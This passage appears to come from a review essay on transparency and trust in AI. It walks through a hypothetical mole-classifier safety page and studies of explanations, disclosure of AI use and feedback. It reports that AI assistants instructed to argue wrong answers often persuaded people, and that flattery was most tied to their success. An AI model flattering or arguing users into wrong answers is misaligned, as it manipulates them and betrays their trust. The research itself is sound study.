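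Dwyer (2011), in *Traces of Digital Trust*, develops a similar idea called trust-enablement, which she credits to Piotr Cofta's team at British Telecom. The idea is that designers should help people reach trust or distrust on their own terms, without assuming that trust is better. Distrust can protect people from exploitation, though it can also make them miss opportunities.

A product's safety page shows the difference. Suppose a company sells a phone app that classifies photographs of moles. It tests the app on 1,000 moles, 50 of them cancerous. The app flags 40 of the cancers and wrongly flags 40 of the 950 harmless moles, so it classifies 950 of the 1,000 moles correctly (40 + 910), or 95 per cent.

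A company practising trust enforcement could write that the app is "95 per cent accurate in a test of 1,000 moles" and quote a dermatologist's praise. Every statement would be true, but a reader would probably not guess that the app had missed one cancer in five.

A company practising trust empowerment would report that half of the 80 moles the app flagged were harmless. It would also report that 10 of the 920 moles the app called harmless were cancers, so about 1 in 92 of these reassuring results was wrong. The page would include separate results for people with darker skin, the name of whoever paid for the test, and a way to complain. It would also identify the version tested, since even retraining a system may turn it into a different one, a question Loi raises.

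Readers could then reasonably make different choices. Someone who faces a six-month wait for a dermatologist might use the app to decide whether to push for an earlier appointment. Someone whose mother died of melanoma might find 1 in 92 too risky and go straight to a clinic. If the company surveyed readers, it might find that they trusted the app less than before. The page would then have failed by the standard of enforcement, even though it had helped both people.

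"All the relevant facts" is still a difficult standard. The company could publish 300 pages of test data that nobody would read, so someone has to choose what to include. The choice should depend on what readers need for their decision, including facts that will put some of them off. If a company never publishes a fact that it expects to reduce sales, it is probably practising enforcement.

It is also hard to test whether a page has empowered anyone. Dwyer, Basu and Marsh (2013), in *Reflections on Measuring the Trust Empowerment Potential of a Digital Environment*, suggest measuring whether users feel less uncertain afterwards, since both trust and distrust reduce uncertainty. They reject an increase in trust as the measure. They also reject asking whether users made the "right" choice, because trust is personal.

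A weakness of this measure is that a reader who sees only "95 per cent accurate" may feel very certain and still be wrong. It would be better to also ask whether readers know how often the app misses a cancer. Only the reader can decide how much risk to accept, but her estimate of that risk can be right or wrong.

### Keeping the phrase "trustworthy AI"

Freiman takes the objections to "trustworthy AI" seriously. People who call machines trustworthy may start to treat the machines as responsible for their actions, which could make it harder to hold anyone to account. But Freiman expects the phrase to survive, because lawmakers in the United States, China and the European Union have already built on it. Freiman therefore wants ethicists to spend less effort on replacing the phrase and more on studying how trust forms in a democracy and what distrust reveals about power and unfair treatment.

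Changing the vocabulary is also unlikely to solve much, given people's habits. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Marsh describes experiments from the 1990s in which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves asked people to work with a computer and then rate it. People who entered their ratings on the same computer were more positive than those who used a different one, as if they wanted to spare its feelings, even though they knew it was a machine. Marsh concludes that people will think about technology in terms of trust whether or not they should. In *What is it like to trust a rock?*, Lewis and Marsh (2022) suggest that researchers should probably help them do it well. The experiments also support Ryan's worry about treating machines as people, since being polite to a computer does not make it more trustworthy.

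Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" because they think "reliable" leaves out the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system. They would treat trust in AI and trust between people as separate but related ideas. The designers of the mole app face one of these ethical choices. They could make the app more cautious, so that it flagged 48 of the 50 cancers but also 150 harmless moles. It would then be right about only 848 of the 1,000 moles, but it would miss 2 cancers instead of 10. Accuracy alone cannot show which version is better, because that depends on how many needless appointments are worth accepting to find another cancer. If "trustworthy" covers this choice, the company needs to tell people which version it picked and why.

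Marsh, by contrast, calls transparency "a red herring" because, as Reinhardt also argued, people who know more about something have less need to trust it. But information is also useful to people who have no wish to trust a system. Freiman wants distrust to lead people to expose unfair treatment, and they need evidence to do that, such as the COMPAS scores that ProPublica analysed.

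## Whether transparency raises users' trust

Some people promote transparency as a way to win users' trust, and researchers have tested many times whether it does. Their tests cannot settle whether that trust is warranted, or whether people are owed transparency even if it doesn't raise trust.

### Ninety studies of explanations

In a meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis statistically combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. They selected the studies from 1,305 records, which they found by searching three databases for computer science publications from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust.

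Squaring the correlation of 0.196 gives about 0.038, so roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust goes along with differences in explainability. If both qualities follow bell curves, about 56 of 100 people whose system is more explainable than the median would have more trust than the median person, compared with about 44 of 100 people whose system is less explainable. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak on the scale they use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

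The narrow confidence interval describes only the average across studies, and the studies disagree a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. In another study of the same kind, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.01 and 0.38 (0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095). A bank that adds explanations to its loan-scoring system can't tell from the average whether its officers will trust the system noticeably more or hardly any more.

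A correlation also doesn't show that explanations increase trust, because people who already trust a system may judge its explanations generously. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis treat trust as confidence that a system will perform predictably, which is closer to reliance than to the kind of trust that somebody can betray. They also focus on non-generative systems, so the figure may not apply to chatbots.

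A study by Cech and Wagner suggests that users may care more about who made a system than about how it works. They worked with residents of a district in Vienna on a digital platform that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it did little to change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. Their trust came largely from believing that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made the tool. The information that affected their trust was therefore about the tool's makers, which is what Walmsley calls outward transparency, rather than an explanation of its outputs.

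### When the result is unwelcome

Experiments give better evidence about causes, because the researchers decide who gets an explanation. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an early experiment that grew out of a dispute over homework grades. Students in a large university class noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when the instructor showed them both the original and the corrected grades.

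Kizilcec ran an experiment in an online course where 103 learners had submitted essays for other learners to grade. An algorithm adjusted the grades to account for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Each learner randomly received one of three messages and then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6. The learners had also graded their own essays, so he could tell whose final grade was more than two points lower than they had expected.

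| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grade | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and how the correction worked | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The grade, the correction and the individual peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The amount of information made no significant difference to trust when averaged over all the learners. Among the disappointed learners, a description of the correction raised trust to the same level as everyone else's, but adding the individual grades removed the benefit. Kizilcec concluded that designers should offer "not too little and not too much" information.

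This is weak evidence for a general rule. The table divides 103 people into six groups of about 17. The trust score averaged four questions about how well learners understood the grading, how fair and accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. None was directly about trust in the algorithm, and an explanation could raise the score just by improving understanding. The middle message also told disappointed learners that the algorithm had corrected for harsh graders, which was partly good news. Describing an algorithm that made no such correction might have raised their trust less.

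Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested the same idea with 929 people in Germany, after registering their predictions. Participants tried out a fictional AI system that allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences and saw either no explanation, a short list of the factors the system considered, or a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. Each participant got what they wanted in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random.

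The short explanation had no advantage. Esch and colleagues found evidence against any overall effect of transparency on trust, and against the idea that explanations matter more after a bad result. The best predictor of trust was whether people got what they had asked for. People also trusted the system more with tasks they considered mechanical than with tasks they thought needed a human touch.

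The researchers measured their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. The factor for transparency and trust was so small that it rounded to zero. Bayes factors depend on assumptions made before seeing the data, and vague assumptions like the software defaults used here tend to favour the model without an effect, so the evidence against an effect is probably weaker than it looks. Still, with about 310 people in each transparency group, a difference as large as the one among Kizilcec's disappointed learners would have been hard to miss.

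The participants knew, however, that they would not really lose a kindergarten place. The explanations also described how the system allocated places in general, but not why this person had missed out.

A study of trust in AI-assisted court rulings had a very different result. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes how researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one.

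These are large increases, but the midpoint of a seven-point scale is normally 4, so the explanations mostly moved people from distrust to near neutral. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 in the group that learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 in the group that learned how it reached its recommendation, so on average they still leaned towards appealing. Fewer appeals would be a good result only if the rulings were right, and the study measured people's trust in the court but not whether the court deserved it.

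According to the researchers, explanations work by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers varied the explanations but not the respect, and the percentage describes a pattern in people's answers. Respect could explain why a court differs from a garden-plot scheme. Judges normally give reasons, so a court that rules against someone without any seems to be treating her with contempt, whereas few people expect detailed reasons for a decision about a garden plot.

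Other research on courts found a similar result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge's decisions were easier to interpret or when the parties got a hearing. The experiments measured perceived fairness, which may affect trust but isn't the same thing.

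Someone who has just lost custody of her children may also care much less about how clearly the court describes its software than someone who is only imagining a lost case. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI affected people whose own cases it had helped to handle in the UK justice system.

### Admitting to the use of AI

Disclosing the use of AI has produced the clearest losses of trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people on the effects of admitting to AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic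 designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

In all these examples, people were judging the person or firm that used AI, not the AI system. Students may think the software grades accurately and still feel that the professor has skipped part of the job. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust mainly to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people consider the conduct less proper. Their experiments therefore don't show that disclosure makes people trust AI less. But they matter for arrangements like the one von Eschenbach describes, in which a patient trusts a doctor who uses AI. If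 the patient thinks less of the doctor for using AI, disclosing it could weaken the trust that was supposed to make up for the AI's opacity.

People who hide their use of AI lose more trust if someone else exposes them than if they disclose it themselves. This gives them a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a professor would lose twice as much trust if exposed as if she confessed. If she cared only about her students' trust, she would keep quiet whenever she thought the chance of exposure was below one half. She would then need another reason to tell them, such as a legal duty like those in Article 50 or a belief that students are entitled to know whether AI graded their essays. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the trust penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

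The amount of detail in a disclosure also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had produced from real reports. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. In the next two sessions, one group saw a single line above each article, for instance that it "was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other group saw a paragraph with a description of what the tool had done, a statement that human editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

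Six people did not notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it. Busy readers may also miss such labels. The researchers excluded these six people and analysed the other 34.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust in an article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source the reader checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
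| Sessions after which the reader would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Trust in the articles fell significantly only when the detailed paragraph appeared above lifestyle articles, from an average of 9.94 to 9.18. Trust in the political articles barely changed. Subscriptions fell significantly only when the paragraph described heavy use of AI, from 50 to 22 per cent. The session without disclosures always came first, so some of the decline might be due to readers growing bored or more suspicious as they went along.

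Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed paragraph to the single line, and 17 said they would think well of outlets that disclose their use of AI. Many of them apparently wanted information that made them less willing to subscribe. These reactions are compatible, since people can want to know something because it might put them off.

### Why the results differ

The effect of transparency on trust probably depends on what is revealed. A bank that publishes an error rate of 2 per cent is as open as one that publishes an error rate of 20 per cent, but it will probably win more trust. Schilke describes a trade-off in which people may gain some trust by being open but lose more because of what they reveal. Kizilcec's middle message revealed a correction for unfair grading, while the professor in Schilke and Reimann's experiment revealed something students could see as a shortcut. These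 disclosures would probably affect trust differently.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear and clinically relevant explanations often increase clinicians' trust in AI, while ambiguous or very technical ones may reduce it. This fits the idea that a moderate amount of transparency is best for trust, but it suggests that what matters is how much the user understands, and a specialist may understand a lot.

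Whether an outcome is welcome also affects trust, but the evidence conflicts on how this interacts with transparency. Kizilcec thinks surprise makes people look for a reason, so only those with an unexpectedly low grade pay much attention to an explanation. If that is right, a study in which most people get what they expect will find that explanations have little effect on average. Esch and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it. One possible reason is that their participants were disappointed but not surprised. Someone who believes 40 other people are competing for the same resources may want a garden plot without expecting to get one, whereas Kizilcec's learners had stated the grade they thought their essays deserved.

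The studies also measured different things. The questions in the court study were about confidence in a legal process, those in the news study were about articles and their publisher, and Kizilcec's were partly about other learners. An explanation could easily increase trust in one of these without affecting the others. The researchers mostly asked their questions within minutes, too, so we can infer little from the results about a loan officer who has worked with the same system for three years.

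People's stated views of an AI system can differ from how they use it. Kraft and colleagues had eight sleep specialists use an AI system, with and without explanations, to find brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep. The specialists overwhelmingly favoured transparency, and seven of them were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes. But their preference for explanations doesn't show that explanations made them trust the system. Kraft and colleagues also cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians could be sceptical about AI advice and still rely on it.

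Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), measured both attitudes and behaviour. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six job applicants, along with an AI system's score for each, and then gave their own scores. Staying closer to the system's score counted as more trusting behaviour. The system's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Explanations made little difference to how closely participants followed the accurate scores, but led them to follow the inaccurate ones more closely. Averaging over all six applicants would have hidden this difference, which matters for judging whether the added trust is deserved.

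Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. If trust means depending on something without checking it each time, the news readers who looked up more sources trusted less. But in interviews, 22 of them gave interest or curiosity as a reason for checking, and 19 mentioned trust. A reader who looks up the source of a story about a NATO summit may just want to know more about the summit.

### Necessary, helpful or sometimes harmful

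These results don't fit the claim that users need transparency before they will trust a system. In Kizilcec's experiment, average trust was highest among learners who got the grade they expected and no explanation. Half of the news readers would have subscribed to an outlet that had told them nothing about its use of AI. These people still knew, for instance, that they were taking a university-style course or reading a news site, so the experiments can't rule out that people need some information before they trust anything. But explainability guidelines call for much more information than that.

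On average, explanations raise users' trust slightly. They seem to help most when an institution gives people bad news and those people think it owes them a reason, although the best evidence for this comes from hypothetical court cases.

Disclosing AI use fits the description "sometimes harmful" if harm means a loss of trust. But people can be better off trusting less, like the readers of the mole app's fuller safety page. Companies that disclose things only to win trust will probably fail to win it fairly often, which would give them a reason to stop disclosing, as Reinhardt worried.

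## Whether explanations or feedback help users trust the right answers

Explanations raise users' trust slightly on average, but that is an improvement only if users place the added trust in correct answers. To test this, researchers have to show people both correct and incorrect answers and count how often they accept each kind.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied whether people and AI could do better together than either could alone. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that acceptance can rise in this way without the pair making better decisions.

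Some newer results are a little more favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The explanations didn't clearly help people reject wrong advice, though. People overruled 37.7 per cent of it with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

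### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can produce fluent arguments for almost any answer, which makes their explanations hard to judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

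There were five groups of 25 people. Everyone saw the problem and the answer, and one group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of these:

- the model's reasoning trace, meaning the step-by-step text it wrote before answering
- a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display
- an argument that the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards
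- arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. One way to check this is to work out how often people rejected the wrong answers. Because half of the answers were right, a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. The share of wrong answers rejected is therefore twice the accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted:

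- Reasoning trace: 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8 per cent
- Arguments for and against: 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1 per cent
- Answer alone: 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7 per cent

So traces did not help people catch errors, while arguments on both sides may have helped a little. Palod and colleagues also report directly how often people accepted wrong answers. The table uses those figures, which differ slightly from the ones above. In them, people rejected 46 per cent of wrong answers, whether they saw the answer with a trace or the answer alone.

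| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accepted answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

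People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones, so the traces were informative, at least in this sample. They widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the arguments for and against did. "Persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though by less than it raised acceptance of right ones.

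The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer. False trust depends on how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47 per cent of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who saw traces would also accept 54 wrong answers but 75 right ones, which lowers the figure to 42 per cent. Palod and colleagues suggest that the answer-only group did badly because its members knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups learned something useful from the explanations.

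Participants' ratings suggest that an unhelpful trace was a decent warning of a wrong answer, but that a helpful one guaranteed very little. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and only 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct, because most of those answers were wrong.

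The choice between traces and arguments on both sides depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people shown traces would accept about seven more of each than people shown arguments on both sides. Someone checking a drug dose should probably prefer the arguments on both sides. But each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference between groups is about as large as its standard error, and the advantage of arguments on both sides in catching errors could be due to chance.

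Other evidence suggests that hearing both sides helps modestly. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose after a debate from 65 to 67 per cent if they had a sound starting point, and from 33 to 40 per cent if they had an erroneous one. Both groups improved a little more when they then discussed the case with two AI judges.

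### Reasoning that displaces what users know

In medicine and lending, users often have information that the system lacks, such as what a doctor has learned from talking to the patient. Lim and colleagues' argument for critical engagement suggests that these users should gain most from seeing the system's reasoning, because they can notice what it leaves out.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played the part of hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined who was worth hiring. The AI never saw the personality score. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates but did for the next 20, when the researchers told them that the AI could not. For each candidate, they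 made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned money for correct decisions but did not find out which ones were correct.

When people saw the personality scores, they agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time if they saw none of its reasoning, 81.3 per cent if they saw a short version and 81.7 per cent if they saw a long one. The length made no significant difference, so shortening the reasoning would probably not solve the problem.

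The extra knowledge also improved decisions less when people could see the reasoning. Between the two halves of the experiment, accuracy rose by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw short reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw long reasoning. These figures overstate the difference in final accuracy, because the reasoning had made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when they and the AI had the same information, and so left them less room to improve. Still, people who saw the reasoning adjusted less than the others did to having more information than the AI.

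The participants were not experts and the task was artificial. A doctor who knows why an omission matters might do better than someone who has just learned a made-up hiring rule from ten examples. But the participants knew what the AI was missing and had already made their own decisions, and a designer could not easily provide more favourable conditions than those.

### Finding out who was right

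People might do better if they could learn from a system's mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

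In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched sides.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, which they felt unsure about, helpful assistants persuaded them 95 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 61 per cent. In the second experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, even though the unhelpful assistant had already given four wrong answers in a row.

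In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. For the last conversation, they chose a question that each student had answered correctly with high confidence (95 per cent on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a message naming an answer as correct. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer.

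| Assistant's first four answers | Feedback, conversation | Feedback, message only | No feedback, conversation | No feedback, message only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 67% | 25% | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 6% | 48% | 16% |

When people were not told the assistant's record, the record made no detectable difference. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers.

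The 67 per cent was in one sense a success for calibration, because people who had seen the assistant get four out of four right had good reason to trust it more than people who had seen it get none right. But in following it this time, they gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of for a wrong one. Feedback had shown them how accurate the assistant had been, but not whether its current answer was right.

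Conversation increased students' overreliance on the assistants. Across the whole experiment, assistants that could argue their case changed 42 per cent of students' minds, compared with 17 per cent for the bare message, and the assistants were always wrong at this stage.

People still had some ability to tell arguments for the truth from arguments for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations, across all four experiments, in which the assistant's record could not explain the result. Assistants succeeded 81 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. Arguing for the truth gave them an advantage of about 17 points among people who had been 90 per cent confident in their own answer, and almost none among people who had been 50 per cent confident. Arguments, like explanations, are more useful as evidence to people who already know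 something about the subject, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

People's stated views of an assistant also differed from their behaviour. Participants in the first experiment rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded 61 per cent of them. In the fourth experiment, AI assistants were more persuasive than human advisers, at 83 per cent against 65 per cent, and they were just as persuasive in the first disagreement. Trust in AI assistants seems to start high and fall when people see mistakes, so people who get no feedback have little reason to lose it.

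Jones and colleagues also found that, across 3,563 conversations, flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success, while appeals to authority were associated with failure. When an assistant flattered the participant in its opening message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so assistants may have flattered people who were already inclined to agree.

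Each participant had five short chats in a single session and earned no money for right answers. Few real chatbots are wrong every time. But real users get much less feedback than these participants did.

### Telling people when a system is likely to be wrong

If people can't find out afterwards whether an answer was right, a warning beforehand might help. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to guess whether certain Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most got suggestions from an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the suggestions, others were also told the system's overall accuracy, and another group saw its confidence in each suggestion. The last group saw how accurate the system was for similar Californians, which the researchers worked out using a second, simpler model trained on the system's mistakes.

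Participants without AI help made 78.0 per cent of their decisions correctly. Those who saw only the suggestions reached 79.0 per cent, and those who also saw the general statement about accuracy reached 79.6 per cent, but neither improvement was significant. People who saw the confidence of each suggestion reached 82.5 per cent, and people who saw the accuracy for similar cases reached 81.5 per cent. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored exactly 80 per cent, so only the groups with case-by-case information beat that score, and only slightly.

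The gains were small partly because the case-by-case confidence figures were sometimes misleading. Behzad and colleagues had chosen examples in which the system reported low confidence for about half of its errors and high confidence for the other half. Compared with people who saw only suggestions, people who also saw confidence figures had about 40 per cent lower odds of following the low-confidence errors, but 2.8 times the odds of following the high-confidence ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the two groups followed wrong suggestions about equally often. The people who saw confidence figures did accept right suggestions more often.

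General warnings seem to help even less. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to rate an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Before they started, some learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the system's prediction a lot. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

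The warning had a small effect on how well participants' ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance, and only on some measures. It had no clear effect on their overall trust in the system. Their calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which fits what Jones and colleagues found, because Ventura and colleagues did not tell participants which predictions were right.

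Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration for individual predictions, while the different introductions added about 3 per cent. But their measure of calibration probably exaggerates the effect of the cases. Someone who noticed nothing and rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on a set where the system was right 70 per cent of the time, and badly calibrated on a set where it was right half the time. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

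### Showing a chatbot's internal state

A more ambitious kind of transparency shows ordinary users what is happening inside the system. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) estimated how strongly a chatbot was expressing six traits, including empathy, toxicity and a tendency to flatter. They based the estimates on the chatbot's activations, the numbers inside its network as it processes text, and displayed the estimates in a coloured chart next to the conversation. Of the 246 participants, some saw a chart that changed with each message, some saw one that stayed the same, and some saw none.

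After chatting for ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot's traits. People who had seen a chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the internal scores, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. People who saw no chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot without getting better at it.

This is some of the better evidence that seeing how a system works internally can help lay users, but it concerns the chatbot's character, not whether its answers are right. The researchers also judged participants' ratings against the same internal scores that the chart displayed, which gave people with a chart an advantage. They reply that participants had to combine many readings into one judgement. But a gap between a rating and an internal score isn't always the user's mistake. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic"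 while its internal empathy score was negative throughout. If its replies really were kind, it is unclear why the score should count for more than the participant's impression.

### Evidence that people can check

People seem to catch more errors when they have something to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment from Sunnie Kim and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations contained contradictions.

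Citations can also point to a calculation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged a chatbot's claims about data. When they could open the steps of the analysis behind each claim, they tended to see right claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, than when they had no explanation. Showing them the computer code worked less well for the wrong claims, presumably because the code was harder to read than the steps.

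Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, report a larger improvement. They showed people pairs of AI-written answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. When the researchers added truthful notes about sources or missing topics, people chose it in 165. But some of the notes almost told people which answer was better, for example by stating that an answer had "no traceable origin". Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Several participants saw no need for sources on questions of opinion.

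Designers can also encourage people to think before they accept an answer. According to *Is That Clear?*, this can reduce overreliance, though users tend to like such designs less. Reducing overreliance isn't enough, because people may start rejecting right answers too. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three ways of improving reliance on language models and found that all three could reduce overreliance but generally failed to make people rely on the right answers.

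### What this means for tested reliability

These experiments give computational reliabilists some encouragement, because users who are poor at spotting errors may do better to accept everything from a system with a good record. Suppose people who saw arguments for and against still accepted 68 per cent of right answers and rejected 53 per cent of wrong ones, but the model was now right 90 times out of 100. They would accept about 61 right answers and reject about 5 wrong ones, making 66 good decisions, while someone who accepted every answer would make 90. Accepting everything is better whenever the model is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. In practice people would probably accept more answers from a better model, but they would have to become much better judges before checking each answer worked better than accepting them all.

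The information that worked best in Behzad and colleagues' experiment was also about reliability. Users can't learn how the system works from a confidence score or from its accuracy for similar people. The accuracy figure is a test result for a narrower group, like the separate results by skin colour that would help users of a mole classifier.

An overall record is much less useful for catching errors because it does not show which outputs to reject. People who had seen the assistant build a perfect record changed right answers to wrong ones on its advice. Where a single mistake could do serious harm, users need evidence about the particular case, such as a source they can open or a fact the system missed. Reliabilists can accept this, but only by granting that reliability alone is not enough for those users.

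The results also cast doubt on the idea that users can learn a system's reliability from their own experience, as the owner of Baron's recipe device could. In the last conversations of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people without feedback were not significantly more likely to follow an assistant that had always been right than one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, they rated the accurate assistant as making fewer mistakes but hardly acted on this. For users who get no feedback, a track record can support warranted trust only if someone who sees the outcomes keeps and publishes it.

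## How explanations and design can produce unearned trust

Most users have no published track record to consult, so they judge an AI system largely by its explanations, its manner and the company's marketing claims. A company can change all of these without changing how the system produces its answers. If people then trust the system more, the extra trust is unearned, because the system is no more reliable and they have no better grounds for trusting it.

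### Explanations that sound right

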